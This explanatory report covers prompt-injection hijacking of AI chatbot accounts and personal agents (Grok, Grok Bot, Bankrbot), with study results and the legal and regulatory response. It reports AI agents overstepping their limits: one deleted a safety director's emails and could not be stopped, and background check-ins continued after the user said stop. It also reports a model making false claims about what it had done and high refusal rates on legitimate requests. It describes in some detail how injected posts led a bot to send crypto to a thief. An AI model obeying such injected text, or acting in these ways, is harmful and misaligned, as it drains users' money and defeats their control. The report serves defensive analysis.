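If a user saves a payment card, the bot can also use it at checkout without asking for approval each time, according to SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. In October 2026, Musk encouraged people to put a photo of their credit card in the chat, but the company advises users to keep payment details out of the chat.

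Musk then posted an uncensored screenshot of a Lego order he had placed through Grok Bot, including his email address and the order number. *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one user posted screenshots that supposedly showed Lego's customer service bot cancelling the order, and another claimed to have ordered 400 more of the same set. Musk denied that anyone had cancelled his order. If the screenshots were genuine, the weakness was in Lego's bot, which accepted details from a public post as proof of identity.

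Strangers' posts can reach Grok Bot as well. Since late August, users have been able to connect their X accounts so that the bot can search posts, read their timelines and check their mentions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X offers free API credits for its Grok Bot*). Someone who tags one of these users could therefore get text to the bot, and a hijacked @grok reply could reach it the same way.

Grok Bot's X connector lets it read X but not post there (Ramonov, 2026, *Grok Bot's X Connector Reads Social Media but Can't Post*). The bot could still post by opening X in its web browser, so the limit would make a chain of copied posts harder to start, but not impossible.

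The user may not be watching when the bot reads a stranger's text. SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines* explains that users can set an incoming email or Slack message to start a task automatically. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that Ido Hoorvitch, a security researcher at NewCore, found that Grok Bot also used connected apps during background check-ins that no user had requested. The check-ins did not appear in the chat history, and telling the bot to stop did not end them. The bot did ask permission before changing anything in an app. An update in November let team administrators turn the check-ins off.

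xAI's main protection against malicious text is Auto Review, in which a second AI model checks risky actions before the bot carries them out. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. It counts only the user's own messages as requests, so an instruction in an email or on a web page should not authorise anything. If an incoming email leads the bot to write one of its own from its own address, the message waits as a draft until the user sends it. Bankrbot had no comparable check in May 2026.

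Auto Review is on by default, but users can turn it off unless their administrator prevents this. SpaceXAI warns that the feature relies on a model's judgement and should not replace other limits on what a bot can do. Auto Review doesn't check everything a bot stores in its memory, where the simulated virus kept its instructions. Bots can contact any website unless their team has set a network policy, so the virus would often have the outside access it needed. However, Auto Review can warn users when an action would share their data, which might stop a bot from sending documents to an attacker's server.

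No company has fully solved prompt injection, and OpenAI calls resistance to it "a hard, open problem". SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that text on a web page could make the Grok assistant leak a user's chats. The Grok assistant is a different product from Grok Bot, but both have to read web pages that anyone could have written.

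Some of the best-known failures of such agents happened without an attacker. A chief executive, Shane Mac, connected Grok Bot to his bank account, and his balances and spending later appeared in his company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. In another case, OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, began deleting large numbers of emails belonging to Meta's director of AI safety, who could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026).

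There does not seem to be a documented case of a stranger's post making Grok Bot spend its user's money. If such an attack worked, the attacker might be able to reuse it against many users, because their bots have the same safeguards. The harm to each user would depend on what they had connected to their bot.

### What stolen human accounts did

People took over important social media accounts long before chatbots had any, sometimes with measurable consequences. On 23 April 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once the AP and the White House denied the story.

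Automated trading probably contributed to the fall, since some programs scanned the news and could sell before a person had checked it. Like executing bots, these programs could act on a false post, although the post did not have to contain a command.

On 15 July 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone and got into the company's internal tools. They targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Many of the posts promised to double any bitcoin that people sent. New York's Department of Financial Services found that the attackers stole over $118,000. The exchange Coinbase blocked more than $1 million in further payments.

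| Case | What the attacker controlled | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | One news account | $136 billion off share values for a few minutes |
| Twitter, 2020 | 45 accounts used for posts | Over $118,000 in bitcoin |
| AIXBT, 2025 | The agent's control panel | About $106,000 in ether |
| @grok's wallet, 2026 | One chatbot reply | About $150,000 in crypto tokens, most of it later returned |

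The security company NeuralTrust puts the theft from @grok's wallet at $150,000, at the low end of the estimates. Even at that figure, one reply by @grok moved slightly more money than posts from 45 Twitter accounts did in 2020. The Twitter attackers had to persuade many people to pay, and exchanges stopped many of those who tried. The attacker in the @grok case needed only one program to follow an instruction, and that program already had access to the wallet that held the money.

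A hijacked @grok reply would be much less likely to move the stock market than the Associated Press post was. The agency had nearly two million followers, and traders relied on it for news. Few traders are likely to treat a chatbot's reply to a stranger as a news report, especially if they know how often Grok gets breaking news wrong. A false announcement about one of Musk's companies might be more convincing, since xAI also posts official statements as @grok.

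### The case against alarm

A single hijacked reply will usually reach few people, and the known financial losses from attacks on chatbot accounts are also small. The thefts involving AIXBT and @grok's wallet totaled roughly $256,000 before any money was returned, and neither is known to have caused failures at other companies. The $136 billion fall in share prices lasted only minutes, which suggests that the effect of even a very damaging false post can be brief when trusted sources correct it quickly.

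Losses have stayed small partly because few chatbot accounts have had access to much money. The May 2026 theft was limited to the tokens in one wallet. Grok Bot can use its owner's accounts and payment cards, but it is less than four months old, so its record is weak evidence of how much damage a successful attack could do.

Quick correction also helps more with some harms than others. Markets can recover after a denial, and an operator can remove a bad instruction from a prompt. But a crypto payment is usually final, and recovering most of the money taken from @grok's wallet seems to have depended on identifying the thief.

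xAI's mistakes in May and July 2025 were also easy to notice. People who asked about baseball and got an answer about South Africa knew something was wrong. Platformer expects later changes to be subtler and more relevant to what users ask. A prompt that slightly favoured one company or politician in thousands of replies might go unnoticed for much longer. Users caught the February instruction because they could read the prompt, but the instructions that caused the July posts were not in the version xAI published.

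## Defences and who is responsible for them

An attacker can hijack a public chatbot account only if they are allowed to tag it, the model accepts their text, and the reply is published. To take money, the attacker usually also needs an executing bot that acts on the reply. Operators, platforms and bot makers can add defences at each of these stages. Money is easiest to protect because ordinary software can limit payments whatever the model does. Harmful words are harder to stop because a person or a program has to judge what they mean.

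### Limits on who may tag the account

A platform can let only paying users tag the chatbot, limit how often each can do so, and suspend those who abuse it. These measures discourage casual abuse and make repeated attempts more expensive. According to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), xAI and X argued that nobody could make images through @grok anonymously any more, because the account now made them only for X Premium subscribers. But an attacker who subscribed with a stolen card would still be hard to trace.

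The study by Fontana and colleagues gives an idea of what quick suspensions could achieve. They confirmed 1,526 cases in which Grok made intimate images of real people, involving 839 users. If X had suspended each user after their first case and none had returned with a new account, the suspensions would have prevented 687 cases (45%), but not the 839 first cases.

Limits on tagging a chatbot also exclude honest people who can't pay or who have many questions. These limits are least effective against someone who needs only one reply, such as a thief who tells a bot to send a payment.

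### Marking outside text as untrusted

An operator can label posts, profiles and web pages as material for the model to read rather than instructions to follow. It can also run a filter that checks them for hidden commands. Users hardly notice the labels, but a filter may block a legitimate question about a suspicious post.

Paul and Nandy (*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, 2026) tested such measures on a system of six AI agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the other five, which did jobs such as retrieving documents and running code. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 malicious texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

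Every agent already had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Even so, 31.2% of attacks succeeded overall, including 31% of those sent in messages between agents. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, separately and together:

| Defence | Attacks in user requests | Attacks in material from tools | Attacks in messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
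| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on what enters and leaves each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Only the tools each agent's job requires | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the last row averages 3.2% over the 14 kinds of attack. They don't explain the discrepancy. By either figure, the four defences together stopped most of the attacks that had worked before.

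The defences added about a quarter of a second to a task with 15 messages, which few users would notice. False alarms are a bigger problem, because the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of messages. If it checks each of the 15 messages once and its errors are independent, about 30% of ordinary tasks will have at least one false alarm.

These success rates may be too high or too low for today's systems. Paul and Nandy tested three older models, including GPT-4o, and reported the worst result for each attack. But they used a fixed set of malicious texts, and an attacker who studied the defences could write better ones. They cite a review in which attackers who adapted this way beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

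Labels also give little protection when a user asks the chatbot to read a profile aloud, because the profile doesn't have to contain any commands for the chatbot to ignore.

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* reported in August 2026 that disguised instructions could still get past Grok's safeguards. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* compares relying on guardrails to putting a rail around a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

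### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to recognise manipulation. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this against social engineering, which is manipulating someone through impersonation, false trust or pressure. Its AI agents used simulated payment, shopping and work apps, while another model played a fraudster who sent them messages. The fraudster might start by requesting $50 for parking and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery.

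Their attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information. They measured it on 160 tasks in Chinese, then ran the same tasks with prompt injections added to the fraudster's messages:

| Model | Social engineering alone | With prompt injection added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
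| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 38.8% | 51.3% |

Adding prompt injection raised GPT-5.4's failures from 29 tasks to 110 and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 56 to 25. He and colleagues think that Claude recognised the injections and then treated the whole conversation as more suspicious. An attacker can choose whether to include an injection, so the higher figure for each model is the better guide to its security. On that basis Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4, although it failed more tasks when there were no injections.

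In the extra training, the small model practised against a fraudster that kept changing its approach. This more than halved the model's failures under social engineering alone, but it still failed in more than a third of tasks.

Resistance to fraud can also make an agent less useful. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests, and 55% with the safety prompt. The trained Qwen model refused only 5%. A safety prompt also led another model, GLM-5, to make more false claims about what it had done, such as that it had called the police.

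Resistance in one language also doesn't guarantee resistance in another. Before any injections, GPT-5.4 failed in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones. This matters for an account like @grok, which answers people in whatever language they use. However, the agents in these tests held long private conversations and had access to money, so the figures are more relevant to executing bots and personal agents than to a chatbot writing one public reply.

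### Checks on the reply

The operator can also check each reply before posting it, which catches some attacks that look harmless in the request, such as an order in Morse code. Grok was posting about 4,700 replies an hour in June 2025, too many for a person to check, but software could check them with little delay. Paul and Nandy's filter took 12 milliseconds per message.

**Links.** The software can compare each address with lists of known malicious sites, or refuse to repeat addresses from advertisements. Either measure might have stopped the scammers who put links in a field that X did not scan. But new addresses may not be on any list, and a traffic distribution system can show the scanner a harmless page and send real visitors elsewhere. Removing all links would be safer, but it would make Grok's sources harder to check, and most of its fact-checks already lack a link.

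Removing other bots' tags from Grok's replies would have kept Bankrbot from receiving its order in May 2026. This defence would inconvenience few users, because few people need one bot to summon another. It fails if a bot that acts on the chatbot's posts reads them without being tagged, and the chatbot's operator may not know that such a bot exists.

A filter can flag replies that resemble payment orders or other commands. It would also catch some innocent replies, such as an answer to a user who asked how to word a transfer. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, it would wrongly flag about 108 of Grok's 4,700 replies an hour. An attacker can also look for wording that the filter misses but the bot still carries out as an order. The more flexible the bot's language model is, the more wordings the filter has to recognise.

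Checks for harmful content have similar limits. In the Amsterdam case, xAI and X described several safeguards against sexualised images but argued that it was technically impossible to guarantee full compliance. Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that sued them, showed that on 9 March 2026 it could still get Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. The court found that the companies had not shown their safeguards worked.

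### Limits on what executing bots accept

Signed messages worked well in the six-agent system, but they would not have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet. A signature shows only who sent a message, and Grok did post the payment order. A record that a stranger had supplied the text could have helped, if Bankrbot had refused orders that came from strangers.

The simplest rule is to ignore chatbot accounts altogether, as Bankrbot did before its developers lost the block in a rewrite. For accounts that a bot does obey, its maker can limit payments in three ways:

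- **Approved recipients.** The bot sends money only to addresses that the owner has already approved.
- **Spending caps.** The bot can't spend more than a fixed amount in a given period.
- **Human confirmation.** The owner has to approve each payment outside the conversation.

These limits hold even when an attacker fools the model, provided that ordinary software enforces them and the model can't change them. If the model orders a payment of 3 billion DRB to a thief, the payment software will reject it because the address is not on the list. With a cap of $1,000 a day, stealing the $174,000 worth of DRB from Grok's wallet would have taken 174 days, giving someone time to notice.

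The model should not decide when to ask for confirmation. The agents that He and colleagues tested verified only about 14.5% of the suspicious claims they could have checked. In the hardest tasks, accomplices controlled the people or services an agent might consult, and confirmed the fraudster's story. Confirmation requests therefore have to go to the owner through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

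Adversa AI likewise recommends requiring confirmation before irreversible actions and showing the user exactly what the agent is about to do. If nobody is available to confirm, it advises blocking the action. The company sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

Each limit still has gaps. An approved exchange can sell the bot a worthless token, an attacker can take small amounts from many wallets, and people who see many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. The limits also don't stop the bot from publishing a false accusation or a malicious link, because neither requires a payment.

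The main objection to these limits is that they remove the convenience people pay for, because an agent that stops to ask about everything is not much better than doing the work oneself. Bankrbot appeals to users because they can move money by writing a post, and companies sell personal agents as assistants that work while their owners are away.

This is a good argument against confirming every payment, but a weaker one against caps and approved recipients. A bot could make small payments to familiar recipients immediately and ask the owner only about payments that are large or go to unfamiliar recipients. Owners willing to risk more of their own money could raise the limits. The argument hardly applies to Grok's wallet, because nobody at xAI was using it and blocking its payments would have inconvenienced no one.

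### Who should do what

The attacker is to blame for an attack but cannot be relied on to prevent one. It makes sense to give each duty to whoever controls the relevant stage and can fix problems there most easily.

The chatbot's operator controls the system prompt, the context and the reply, so it should be responsible for what the account posts. It should also act on warnings. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes a researcher who reported several prompt injection weaknesses to xAI in 2024, all of which the company closed as "Informational". Defences also depend on staffing. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

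The platform controls who can tag the chatbot, which advertisements run and where links can appear. It also holds the records that show which account made a request. It should therefore scan links, suspend abusers and preserve evidence when abusers delete their posts.

The maker of a bot that moves money in response to posts decides whose posts it acts on, and should bear most of the responsibility when it acts on the wrong one. A chatbot's operator can't be expected to know about every bot that might act on the chatbot's posts. For example, xAI didn't ask Bankr to give @grok a wallet.

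The same company owns both the operator of @grok and the platform it runs on, so it can't reasonably blame a gap between the two on someone else. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes SpaceX Super Intelligence as the structure that houses X, xAI and Grok. AskPerplexity is run by a different company, Perplexity, so X and Perplexity would each have to handle part of the defence.

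### What courts have decided

The ruling most relevant to hijacked text came from the Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht Hamburg) in September 2025. The court's order shows that @grok wrote, in a reply to a user that August, that a large share of the campaign group Campact's money came from German federal funds. Campact sued, and the court issued a preliminary injunction banning xAI from spreading the false statement.

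According to *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court held that xAI had made a statement its own by presenting it on an account it operated, even though an AI had written it. The court thought users might even trust the account more because the chatbot said it relied on facts. xAI had to prove the statement was true but offered no evidence.

A Munich court similarly held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI-generated summaries, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. This ruling is also provisional.

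In the Netherlands, the Amsterdam court granted two bans requested by Offlimits on 26 March 2026, with penalty payments if the companies disobeyed. The first bans xAI, Grok's operator, from generating child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. The second bans the platform X from offering Grok for as long as xAI breaks those rules.

A pending British case will test how far an operator can defend itself by arguing that users wrote the prompts. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing SpaceXSI in London over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. In its defence, dated 29 October 2026, the company argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic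 details and published the results from an account it controls.

### What regulators have done

Most official action concerns the wave of sexualised images that began in late 2025. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that the case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the risks its services create.

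Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. That week, a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in pictures took effect.

The UK media regulator, Ofcom, has been investigating X since 12 January. In February it said that the Online Safety Act does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. The Act can apply to the same pictures once someone posts them on X.

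Ofcom audited X and Grok using its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator is investigating X and xAI.

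In the United States, Virginia and Oregon filed coordinated lawsuits on 23 November, and New Mexico has also sued. Virginia and Oregon say the company misled people about Grok's safety. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court accepts that argument, a state could act against weak safeguards even if the company had made no false promises.

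Women are also pursuing a proposed class action over sexual images Grok made of them. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people make such images without consent. xAI tried and failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

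Outside these places, Turkish courts ordered blocks on Grok's posts in 2025, and Claims Journal mentions investigations of the sexualised images in several countries.

### Whether the rules cover hijacking by outsiders

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a case in which a hijacked chatbot reply spread a malicious link or moved money, but some existing rules probably apply to parts of the problem.

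The DSA comes closest for large platforms. Article 34 requires them to consider how deliberate manipulation of their service, including automated exploitation, affects the risks they must assess. The Commission has also shown that it will hold a platform responsible for failing to control outsiders. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Scammers who use a chatbot to publish links that X bans from advertisements create a similar risk.

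The EU's AI Act has a rule against outsiders exploiting a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs, but the rule covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. A chatbot on social media would not normally be classed as high-risk.

The Hamburg ruling could also matter when an attacker tricks a chatbot into posting something. If an operator adopts a statement by publishing it on its own account, it may still be responsible when a stranger chose the words. But Campact's case concerned a false answer, and there is no sign that anyone had tricked Grok into giving it. A court might be more lenient if the operator had taken reasonable precautions and an attacker got around them.

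Theft and fraud laws probably cover someone who takes crypto tokens by deceiving a bot. Whether tagging a public account counts as breaking into a computer is less clear, because anyone is allowed to do it. The legal duties of companies that make bots that carry out commands are also uncertain. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks, but Bankr is not one. Someone who lost money because Bankrbot obeyed the wrong post would probably have to rely on Bankr's terms of service or ordinary negligence law, and no court seems to have decided such a case.
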